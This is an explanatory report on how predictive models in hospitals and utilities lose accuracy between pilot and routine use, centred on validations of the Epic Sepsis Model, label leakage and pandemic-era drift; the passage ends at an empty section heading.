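# AI failures that appear between pilot and production in hospitals and utilities

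## What changes when a pilot becomes routine use

Hospitals and utilities use predictive models to estimate things their staff cannot observe yet, or cannot observe cheaply, such as which patient will deteriorate overnight, how much electricity a region will draw tomorrow afternoon, or which buried pipes contain lead. Developers fit a model to past records, and the model then turns each new record into a number, a flag or a paragraph of text that someone acts on. Organisations usually try a model on a small scale before relying on it, but a model that did well in the trial can still miss cases, raise too many false alarms or lose accuracy once the trial is over.

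### What the models do and who acts on them

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the US had predictive AI in their electronic health record in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. The share was 86% among hospitals that belong to a larger system and 37% among independent ones. About nine in ten of the hospitals with predictive AI had models that estimate how inpatients will fare. Such a model scores each patient at regular intervals, and a high score may lead to a nurse's visit, a blood test or an antibiotic. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes from a large vendor of hospital record software.

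Imaging models mark scans that may show disease, and a radiologist then decides whether to read them sooner or order another test. Language models draft notes for a clinician to correct and sign. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals had text-generating AI in the health record in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

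The best-known use in utilities is demand forecasting. *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England* (2026) lists the decisions that depend on the forecast: which power plants to schedule, how to manage congestion on transmission lines, how much reserve capacity to hold, and how to clear the energy market. If the forecast is too low, the operator has to find power at short notice, and if it is too high, somebody pays for plants that were not needed. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine-learning applications in the daily operation and long-term planning of the Texas grid, which supplies more than 27 million customers.

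Utilities also use models to rank jobs for their crews. One of the functions that *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) goes through with electric utilities is asset management, which covers the health of equipment and the order in which to maintain or replace it. A model can rank transformers by their estimated chance of failure, and crews start at the top of the list. Water agencies look for lead pipes in much the same way, except that a crew has to dig to find out whether the model was right.

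### Pilot, silent trial and production

A pilot is a limited trial of a system, at few sites or for a short time, usually with extra staff attention and checked data. Production is routine use, in which real decisions depend on the system's output. Between the two, or before both, an organisation can run a silent trial (sometimes called "shadow mode"), in which it feeds live data to the model but hides the output from the people who make decisions. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) places this second of three stages, after model development and before a clinical evaluation in which the output can influence care.

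A wrong prediction in a silent trial harms nobody, but the trial can't show what staff would do with the predictions. Few examples have been published. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical scores, and far fewer checked the model's output against what was actually the case in the clinic. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) adds that no formal guidelines for such trials exist. Evidence from later stages is even scarcer. According to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026), researchers could link only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration to a registered prospective trial, and only three devices had undergone an evaluation of clinical effectiveness.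 Companies may run tests that they never register or publish, so these counts measure only the public evidence.

At least six things change on the way from pilot to production.

The sites change. A pilot runs at a site where somebody wanted it, often the one that supplied the training data. Production extends the system to hospitals with different scanners and record-keeping habits, or to service areas with different housing and weather.

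Staffing changes when a pilot becomes routine use. During a pilot, a project team may check every alert and phone the ward when something seems odd. In routine use, the alert goes to a nurse who has several other patients and no special interest in the software.

A less obvious change is in data quality, which Ötles, Oh and colleagues measured in *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021). Their model estimates the risk that a patient at the University of Michigan's hospital will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection common in hospitals. They developed it on a research database that receives records between a day and a week after staff enter them, but in live use it had to work from a separate feed with a delay of under eight hours. The two sources also differ in content, because staff may backdate measurements, so a blood pressure time-stamped two o'clock may have reached the computer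 at five. A test on stored data can therefore include information that nobody would have had at the time. Over twelve months and 26,864 hospital stays, with the scores hidden from clinicians, the model did slightly worse than in the test on stored data from the year before. Ötles and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the data feed and little to changes in patients or care, although the pandemic fell within the period.

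The case mix (the proportions of easy, hard and healthy cases) also changes. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that vendors' test sets may have a larger share of obvious disease, and better images, than are found in a screening programme. Such a test set inflates measured accuracy even if no one has made a mistake.

Changes in incentives are harder to document. A pilot's sponsors want a result that justifies continuing, and they will put in the hours to get it. Once the organisation has bought the system, its maintenance competes with everything else in the budget. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* recommends that a successful pilot lead straight to a plan for long-term maintenance, and the grid operator PJM (2024) likewise treats sustaining AI as having needs beyond those of deployment. The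 Idaho workbook of Jones and colleagues reports that only 5% of AI pilots deliver lasting value. That figure comes from data across many industries and concerns return on investment, so it is weak evidence of how often a model in a hospital or a control room becomes inaccurate.

The last change is duration. A three-month pilot covers one season, so a demand model piloted from May to July has not been tested in a January storm. Production lasts for years, long enough for diagnosis codes, equipment and treatments to change. Of the US hospitals with predictive AI, 79% told Chang and colleagues that they evaluate or monitor models after launch, but only 58% do so for all or most of their models.

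### How to read the accuracy figures

Many hospital models produce a score, and the hospital picks the alert threshold, above which the system raises an alert. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the system flags, specificity is the share of well patients it does not flag, and positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Raising the threshold normally gives fewer false alerts but more missed cases.

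Sensitivity and specificity describe the model within the ill and within the well. Positive predictive value depends on how many people there are in each group. With *p* for the share of patients who are ill,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

A hospital might apply a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity to 1,000 patients on a ward where 20% are ill, and then to 1,000 patients on a ward where 2% are ill.

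| Per 1,000 patients | 20% ill | 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 20 |
| True alerts | 160 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 40 | 4 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 67% | 14% |

The model is the same in both columns. On the first ward 67% of alerts are right, while on the second a nurse answers about six false alarms for each real case. To reach 67% on the second ward with the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.2%. This is the base-rate problem, the simplest way for a good pilot on very sick patients to turn into a nuisance across a whole hospital. The calculation holds sensitivity fixed, but if the ill patients on the second ward are at an earlier stage and harder to recognise, the model will also miss more of them.

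AUROC, the figure that developers quote most, is the probability that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. AUROC summarizes ranking across all thresholds, so it is convenient for comparing models but rather poor for planning a ward's work, because a ward uses one threshold. It is the same in both columns of the table, as long as the scores among cases and among non-cases stay the same.

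Any single performance figure can mislead when read alone. In a silent trial in Toronto by Kwong and colleagues, a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants' ultrasound images had 100% sensitivity but zero specificity, because it flagged every kidney. Its AUROC had fallen from 0.90 in development to 0.50.

A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the patients it gives an 80% risk have the condition. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Doubling every risk, from 5% to 10% and from 20% to 40%, would leave the order of the patients, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but a rule such as "treat above 30%" would select different patients. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes research that followed seven models of acute kidney injury over nine years and found that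 their ranking stayed stable while their calibration deteriorated.

Demand forecasts need another measure because they don't produce alerts that can be right or wrong. The usual one is mean absolute percentage error, the average size of a forecast's misses as a percentage of the actual values. This average can hide a large miss. A forecast that misses by 2% on 364 days and by 20% on the day of an ice storm has an error of about 2.05% for the year. For rankings, such as lists of pipes to dig up, the practical measure is the hit rate, the share of inspections or excavations that find what the crew was looking for.

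### Dataset shift in symbols

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. If *X* stands for the inputs (age, blood pressure and laboratory results, or temperature and hour of the day) and *Y* for the outcome (illness, or demand), the training data are a sample from a joint distribution P(*X*, *Y*). This distribution equals P(*X*) × P(*Y*|*X*), where P(*X*) describes how often each kind of input occurs and P(*Y*|*X*) describes what outcome tends to go with it. It also equals P(*Y*) × P(*X*|*Y*). Guan and colleagues distinguish three basic shifts according to which of these parts changes.

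**The distribution of inputs, P(*X*), can change** while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. The model then has to handle cases that were rare in its training data, and it may predict them poorly. A textbook example is a hospital model built on elderly patients and then used on younger ones. The Toronto kidney model was trained on JPEG images, but many of the new images were PNG files. The infants in the silent trial were also younger. Kwong and colleagues first tried adjusting for age and for the side of the kidney, which hardly helped. Saving the new images as JPEG files brought the AUROC back to about 0.85. On the grid, extreme cold shifts the inputs to a demand model in the same way, and *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) identifies one cold spell in Alberta, Canada, as a period of drift.

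**The outcome rate, P(*Y*), can change.** Cases become more or less common, but each case looks as it did before. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the model is moved to a hospital where 20% do, it underestimates the risk. The two wards in the table above differ in the same way. Suppose a utility fits a failure model to transformers in their first decades and keeps using it as the fleet ages. If failures double but the warning signs stay the same, the predicted probabilities will be too low, even if the ranking is still sound.

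**The relation between inputs and outcomes, P(*Y*|*X*), can change**, so that the same inputs go with a different outcome. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* points out that a model of COVID-19 deaths built on patients from before vaccination would dangerously overestimate the risk afterwards. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) gives an example from the electricity grid. In 2020 a high share of solar generation went with low electricity prices, as expected, since solar costs almost nothing to run. That link weakened in the energy crisis of 2022.

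The three types are harder to separate in practice than in theory. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) notes that P(*X*) and P(*Y*|*X*) can change together, and that a correction designed for only one of them then fails. How a change is classified also depends on which inputs the developers chose. Rooftop solar panels lower the demand that a utility sees at a given temperature and hour, which is a change in P(*Y*|*X*) for a model that uses only temperature and hour. If the model also uses the number of panels, much of the same development becomes a change in P(*X*). Speed matters too, because a gradual decline can go unnoticed unless somebody keeps measuring, as Guan and colleagues warn. The Alberta research classifies the pandemic and wildfires as sudden drift and the spread of solar panels as gradual drift.

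### Three origins of failure

Dataset shift describes what happened to the data, but not whether anyone could have known about the fault. Sorting failures by when the fault arose is more useful for judging that.

*Faults present at launch but untested* exist on the first day of production, and better testing could have found them. Examples are the image files in Toronto and the late-arriving blood pressure in Michigan. A good test for this category is whether the fault would have shown up if the organisation had run the model on its own live data for a while with the output hidden.

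*Faults created by deployment itself* occur only when people can see the output, so a silent trial cannot produce them. Staff may accept a wrong prediction despite contrary evidence (automation bias), or stop reading alerts after too many false ones (alert fatigue). They may also act on a prediction and so alter the records that analysts later use to judge or retrain the model (a feedback loop). *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* makes the general point that introducing an algorithm may change practice, so that new data no longer match the data used to develop the algorithm.

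*Faults that arrive later* come from changes in the world or the organisation after launch, such as a new disease, a new set of diagnosis codes or a broken data connection. No test at launch would have caught them, so the defence is to keep checking the system while it is in use.

Researchers don't know how often each of these failures occurs, even in hospitals, where they have looked hardest. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for empirical work on clinical AI after the development stage and found only 18 studies they could include. The direct evidence from live use was weighted towards radiology and rich countries. The review excluded vendors' documents and regulators' databases, which may record some of the failures.

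Some failures have more than one origin. The 98 false alerts per 1,000 patients in the table are a fault present at launch, which a silent trial would have counted, but how nurses respond after the fiftieth is a result of deployment. Weather failures are also hard to classify, because the cold arrives after launch but the model's weakness in the cold was there all along. It seems sensible to classify them by whether the utility had a comparable cold spell in its records. If it did, it could have replayed those days through the model before relying on it, so the fault counts as untested. If it didn't, the fault counts as one that arrived after launch.

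## Sepsis alerts that came too late to help

Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection starts to damage its own organs. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) estimate that it contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. Doctors need to treat it early with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. Sepsis is hard to recognize early because its first signs, such as a fever or a fast pulse, also occur in patients with other conditions. "We still miss a lot of patients with sepsis," the intensive-care doctor Tom Valley says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

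A sepsis alert is most useful when it reaches a clinician who does not yet suspect sepsis. An alert about a patient already on antibiotics may be accurate without changing the patient's care.

To test such alerts, evaluators have to decide when sepsis began, and no single test shows this. US researchers and agencies use at least three definitions that a computer can apply to hospital records. SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge hospitals, requires two signs of general inflammation and one malfunctioning organ within six hours. Sepsis-3, common in research, requires a malfunctioning organ and a suspected infection, as shown by a culture and antibiotics. The surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is also based on cultures, antibiotics and malfunctioning organs. Under the last two definitions, a patient whom no clinician tested or treated for infection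 does not count as a case.

### How the Epic Sepsis Model produces a score

Epic Systems released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The company used records from three health care organisations, covering 405,000 patient encounters according to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model is a logistic regression, which has the general form

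ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

where *p* is the estimated probability of sepsis, each *x* is an item from the patient's record and each *b* is a fixed weight that the developers obtained from past cases. The fitting procedure penalises large weights, so that the model does not pick up accidents in the training data. Epic's software turns the result into a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 or 20 minutes (the Michigan studies give both figures). The first time the score reaches the hospital's threshold, staff can get an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

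The inputs include antibiotics. When a doctor orders them, one of the *x* values can change from 0 to 1. If its weight is positive, the score rises at the next calculation even though nothing in the patient's body has changed.

### The 2021 validation in Michigan

Epic's documentation gave its sepsis prediction model an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Ötles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 using the records of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

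At the threshold of 6, the model produced an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 (67%) of the patients with sepsis. Per 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis and 181 set off an alert. Of those alerts, 22 were correct, a positive predictive value of 12%, and 159 were false. The other 44 patients with sepsis got no alert.

Some of the false alarms follow from the base rate. Even if the model had caught all 66 cases while raising the same 159 false alarms, only 29% of its alerts would have been right. The base rate does not explain the 44 cases it missed.

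These figures count each stay once, at the first alert, so staff would evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they instead re-examined a patient every time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

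Wong, Ötles and colleagues also estimated how much the alerts would have added to ordinary care. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, which is 7% of the septic patients, about 5 per 1,000 stays, or one for every 38 alerts. Epic defended the model with the same figure, telling Jercich that in real-time use it would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Both readings seem only partly fair to me.

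For a disease this deadly, 183 patients is a lot, but the estimate depends on staff reading the 38th alert as carefully as the first, and alert fatigue makes that doubtful.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gives two reasons why Epic's own figure was so much higher (Malcom, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which doctors and hospitals apply differently. It also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh does not call Epic's analysis wrong, and describes the dispute as one over the definition and timing of sepsis. But a model trained to recognise the moment of intervention learns to detect sepsis that a clinician already suspects.

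### Scores that rise after the doctor has acted

A test can credit sepsis software with an early warning when its score rose because a doctor already suspected sepsis. In an invented case, a patient's temperature climbs at noon. At one o'clock a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, antibiotics and a lactate test (high lactate in the blood is a warning sign). At a quarter past one the software takes the new orders into account and raises the patient's score from 4 to 9. At four o'clock the patient's kidneys begin to fail, and the patient first meets the formal definition of sepsis. An analyst who takes the highest score before four o'clock will record a correct prediction with almost three hours' warning, although the doctor already suspected sepsis at one. If the analyst includes all scores until the patient leaves hospital, those from after four o'clock also count as predictions.

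Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the inputs. Antibiotics are a known source of leakage in Epic's model. The model is proprietary, so outsiders know less about other sources, but Jenna Wiens, who worked on the 2024 study, suspects that some of the other data also partly reflect what clinicians were thinking.

Kamran and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. Of these stays, 4.9% involved sepsis. They took the highest score in each stay and calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time with an earlier cut-off.

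| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order that suggested treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests. With that cut-off, the ranking was no better than chance. The positive predictive value was 5%, about the same as the share of stays with sepsis, so picking patients at random would have worked as well. In 85% of the septic stays, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis.

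Blood cultures made the largest difference of the four. Counting only scores from before the culture order gave an AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.61 for scores from before the fluids order. Doctors tend to order a culture when they strongly suspect infection, so this pattern fits the idea that the model's scores were following their judgement.

Epic's model may also have performed worse early in a stay because it had less data. The median septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time of the formal criteria. To check this explanation, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders. When they moved the cut-off from the criteria to the first order, the simple model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 and Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. As a rough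 estimate, 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop came from the earlier, harder task and the remaining 0.06 from its dependence on what clinicians did. Leakage made Epic's model look better than it was, but removing the leak would not by itself have produced a good early warning.

The orders are also an imperfect sign of suspicion, since a doctor may measure lactate for other reasons, and all the data come from one hospital. Even so, the fault was present at launch, and a silent trial could have revealed it if the analysts had stopped counting at the first order. Instead, researchers at a customer's hospital found it in scores the hospital had stored during normal operation.

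### Why accuracy differed between hospitals

Michigan might have been an unusually difficult site for the model. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* covers more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022, a period that includes the pandemic surge in sepsis alerts. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

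For *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each hospital. The two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of encounters, had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56. The two with the least, between 4% and 5%, both had AUROCs of 0.72. A higher base rate doesn't by itself lower AUROC, so the patients must differ in some way. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in people who are already very sick. A cancer patient, for example, may have a fast pulse and an abnormal white blood cell count without any infection. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the three factors, which tend to occur together. One hospital also had an AUROC of only 0.60 with a sepsis rate of 6.5%.

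Patel and colleagues then pooled these results with the two Michigan studies and got an AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 0.70. Epic's reported range of 0.76 to 0.83 lies entirely above that interval. The pooled analysis includes 922,754 patients, but some stays are probably counted twice because the two Michigan studies cover overlapping periods at the same hospital. Almost all of the variation between results (99.7%) reflects real differences between sites rather than chance, so a hospital could learn little from the average about how the model would perform on its own wards.

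### Epic's reply and the second version

In 2021, Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. It called their configuration hypothetical and said their threshold of 6 was low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Epic said doctors and nurses on the ward would use a higher threshold and get fewer false alarms. But 6 was within Epic's suggested range, and Kamran and colleagues describe it as the threshold Michigan used for its alerts.

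A later study raised the opposite complaint. TechTarget reports that at five hospitals, Epic's model gave later warnings and missed more cases than older checklists that score a few vital signs and laboratory values. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* reports that Epic replied this time that the researchers had set the threshold higher than most of its customers do. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so no choice of threshold explains a value of 0.63, although each of Epic's replies is reasonable on its own terms.

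STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, based on company documents, that Epic began recommending that the model be trained on each hospital's own data, adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. These changes closely match the criticisms. The second version, from 2022, combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

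Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the old and new versions of Epic's model on the same 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. All four had tuned the new version to their own records. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. In the cases it caught, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four systems. This is good evidence that Epic largely fixed the timing problem.

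Most of the new version's alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct, roughly double the old version's share. That threshold was a score of 14 at one system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's could miss many cases or get many extra false alerts. The new version also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless blood count results are available. At Michigan, it came too late for the 30% of patients with sepsis who met the criteria before they had a usable score, and the study left them out of its accuracy figures.

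Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024, over 198,494 encounters. The AUROC was 0.94 under SEP-1, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the CDC's definition. At a threshold that balanced misses against false alarms, the model flagged 21% of encounters and caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, with a median warning time of 3.4 hours. Eleven percent of the flags were correct.

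The high AUROC is partly due to the mix of patients in the sample. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and patients with minor problems such as a sprained ankle are easy to rank below those with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75. The early Michigan studies looked at inpatients, so comparing their 0.63 with the new 0.89 exaggerates the improvement. The comparison by Wong, Currey and colleagues avoids this problem because it tested both versions on the same patients.

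Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test for leakage and concluded that accuracy was not significantly lower before treatment began. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds because they dated Sepsis-3 onset from the first culture or antibiotic. Scores from before onset therefore already came before those orders, and removing later scores could hardly change the result. The lactate order is a better cut-off, and using it lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

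A model's measured accuracy also depends on how analysts count its predictions. Most studies use each patient's highest score before sepsis, but staff see a stream of scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version both per patient and per prediction in 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction, and the share of alerts that were correct was 14.5% and 4%, respectively. The per-patient method suits a hospital that puts a flagged patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, while the per-prediction method is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert.

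When the meta-analysis appeared in 2026, Epic responded in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate and customise models locally. The first point is true of the sepsis model, since all the pooled results concern version one. But by Epic's own count, more than 100 health care organisations still used that version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

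### Sepsis Watch, COMPOSER and TREWS

Duke University has used its Sepsis Watch model continuously since November 2018. The model is a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in sequence and can therefore account for changes in the patient. Its developers trained it on Duke records from 2014 and 2015. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, applied it to past records from four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system in Ohio. The sample included 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021, 3.4% of them with sepsis. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 and varied little between sites.

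That is an impressive result for a model several years old in another state. The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* reports that, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 16% to 24% of alerts were correct and the average warning was between 3.4 and 4.9 hours. The share of correct alerts was close to that of Epic's second version. The sample again consisted of emergency visits, which make ranking easier.

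The design also doesn't rule out leakage, because the model's inputs include medications and a patient counted as septic only after a blood culture order. The researchers measured the warning time up to when a patient met the formal criteria, not up to the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, so some of those hours may have come after a doctor had already acted. The validation wasn't fully independent, since several of the researchers work at Duke. Because it used old records, it also couldn't show whether patients in Ohio would have fared better with the model.

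COMPOSER, a deep learning model from the University of California San Diego, Sepsis Watch and TREWS also have higher reported AUROCs than Epic's second version, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues. These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the tools, because changing the definition of sepsis at Mass General Brigham moved the AUROC of one unchanged model by 0.09, as much as many of the gaps between competing products.

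The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and sold by Bayesian Health, has been studied for its effect on deaths as well as its accuracy. A 2022 study followed more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals while the system was in use. Medical Device Network reports a sensitivity of 82%. Patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. Bayesian Health (2026) announced in May that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the product, the first continuous AI monitor for sepsis to receive clearance.

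The 18% figure comes from comparing patients whose clinicians responded promptly with patients whose clinicians did not, and nobody assigned the prompt responses at random. A ward that answers alerts quickly may also have more nurses, and a doctor may respond faster when the case is clear and easier to treat. The figure is therefore better evidence for prompt treatment than for the software, and it is weak evidence about a hospital where staff ignore most alerts.

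Epic's first version has outcome studies too, and their results conflict. The lead researcher of an emergency department study, partly funded by a maker of sepsis diagnostics, told The Hospitalist that the alert "is not improving the time to ordering of antibiotics". A before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of in-hospital death from sepsis after the alerts were turned on, but Dutta and colleagues consider it prone to bias. The Cull study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis may record milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no additional patients survive.

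The trial with the strongest design randomised emergency patients whom the model had flagged at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. Doctors and pharmacists could see the warning for one group, while the other group received usual care. MetroHealth reports that the first group got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The model's first version ranked patients better in MetroHealth's emergency department than in Michigan, with an AUROC of 0.77 by a later measurement. The warning also went to a pharmacist who could help get antibiotics to the patient.

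## Hospital models after patients, records or software change

Epic's first sepsis model already had its main faults when hospitals switched it on. Other models work well at launch but lose accuracy later without any change to their code. Researchers call this decline performance drift. A major cause is dataset shift, which can start when a hospital's patients, treatments or records change. A vendor can also change the software itself, which may add or remove faults.

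### More sepsis alerts from fewer patients

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from Epic's sepsis model because nurses had reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The count used a threshold of 6 and allowed at most one alert per patient per day.

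From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell from 10,159 to 6,634, while alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were missing, which explains part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The rest of the rise comes from 410 extra alerts a day, which the cancellations cannot explain. Two weeks later, the count had reached 1,504 a day. The share generally rose at large hospitals, while small ones varied more.

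In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain why Michigan switched the model off. One of them chairs the committee that made the decision. They write that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before 2020, a fever was a fairly good reason to look for bacteria, but by April 2020 many feverish patients had a virus. In the notation of the first section, this is a change in P(*Y*|*X*). The letter also mentions a change in the patients' demographics, which is a change in P(*X*).

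Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so nobody has shown how many of the extra alerts were wrong. They point out that even correct alerts can disrupt a short-staffed ward, and that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections. Severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis, so an alert could be correct and still prompt a doctor to order antibiotics, which do nothing against a virus. Pausing the alerts was reasonable whether or not they were correct, but the number of alerts is better evidence of a heavier workload than of lost accuracy.

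### Cancer patients the model no longer flagged

The pandemic caused a model at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics to flag too few patients. Before each appointment, the model estimates the patient's chance of dying within 180 days. Since January 2019, a risk of 10% or more has prompted the doctor to consider discussing end-of-life care with the patient. The model had an AUROC of 0.89 in an earlier test on live data.

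*Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 237,336 appointments from 2019 and 2020. Before the pandemic, the algorithm flagged 58.8% of the patients who died within 180 days. Between June and December 2020, it flagged 42.3%. The patients' age, other illnesses and overall death rate had hardly changed.

The likely explanation is a change in which patients had blood tests. The model uses laboratory results from the previous six months, and the share of appointments with no such results rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. In the later period, the average predicted risk was 1.5% for appointments without results and 14.0% for those with them. Normally, a patient whose doctor orders no blood tests is probably doing well, so it was reasonable for the model to predict lower risk when results were missing. In 2020, a very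 ill patient might also have had no tests because of stay-at-home orders or fear of infection. A broken connection to the laboratory's computer could lower the scores in the same way.

Missing tests probably account for only part of the decline. If an extra 6.4% of appointments had no results, and their risk scores were about 12.5 points lower, the average would fall by about 0.8 points, but it fell by 2.2. Telephone and video appointments rose from almost none to about a quarter of the total, but they scored only 0.9 points lower than visits in person, which would add about 0.2 points to the fall. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the patients may also have differed in ways the records did not capture, such as how far their cancer had spread.

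According to a summary of the journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), neither the model's calibration nor its overall ability to rank patients by risk declined markedly. That is compatible with the loss of sensitivity, because a small fall in the scores can push many patients below a 10% threshold while leaving their order almost unchanged. Anyone monitoring only the AUROC would have had little reason to worry. The fault was also harder for staff to notice than the one in Michigan, because it left doctors without prompts instead of sending nurses alerts they could complain about.

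### Five years of scores for US veterans

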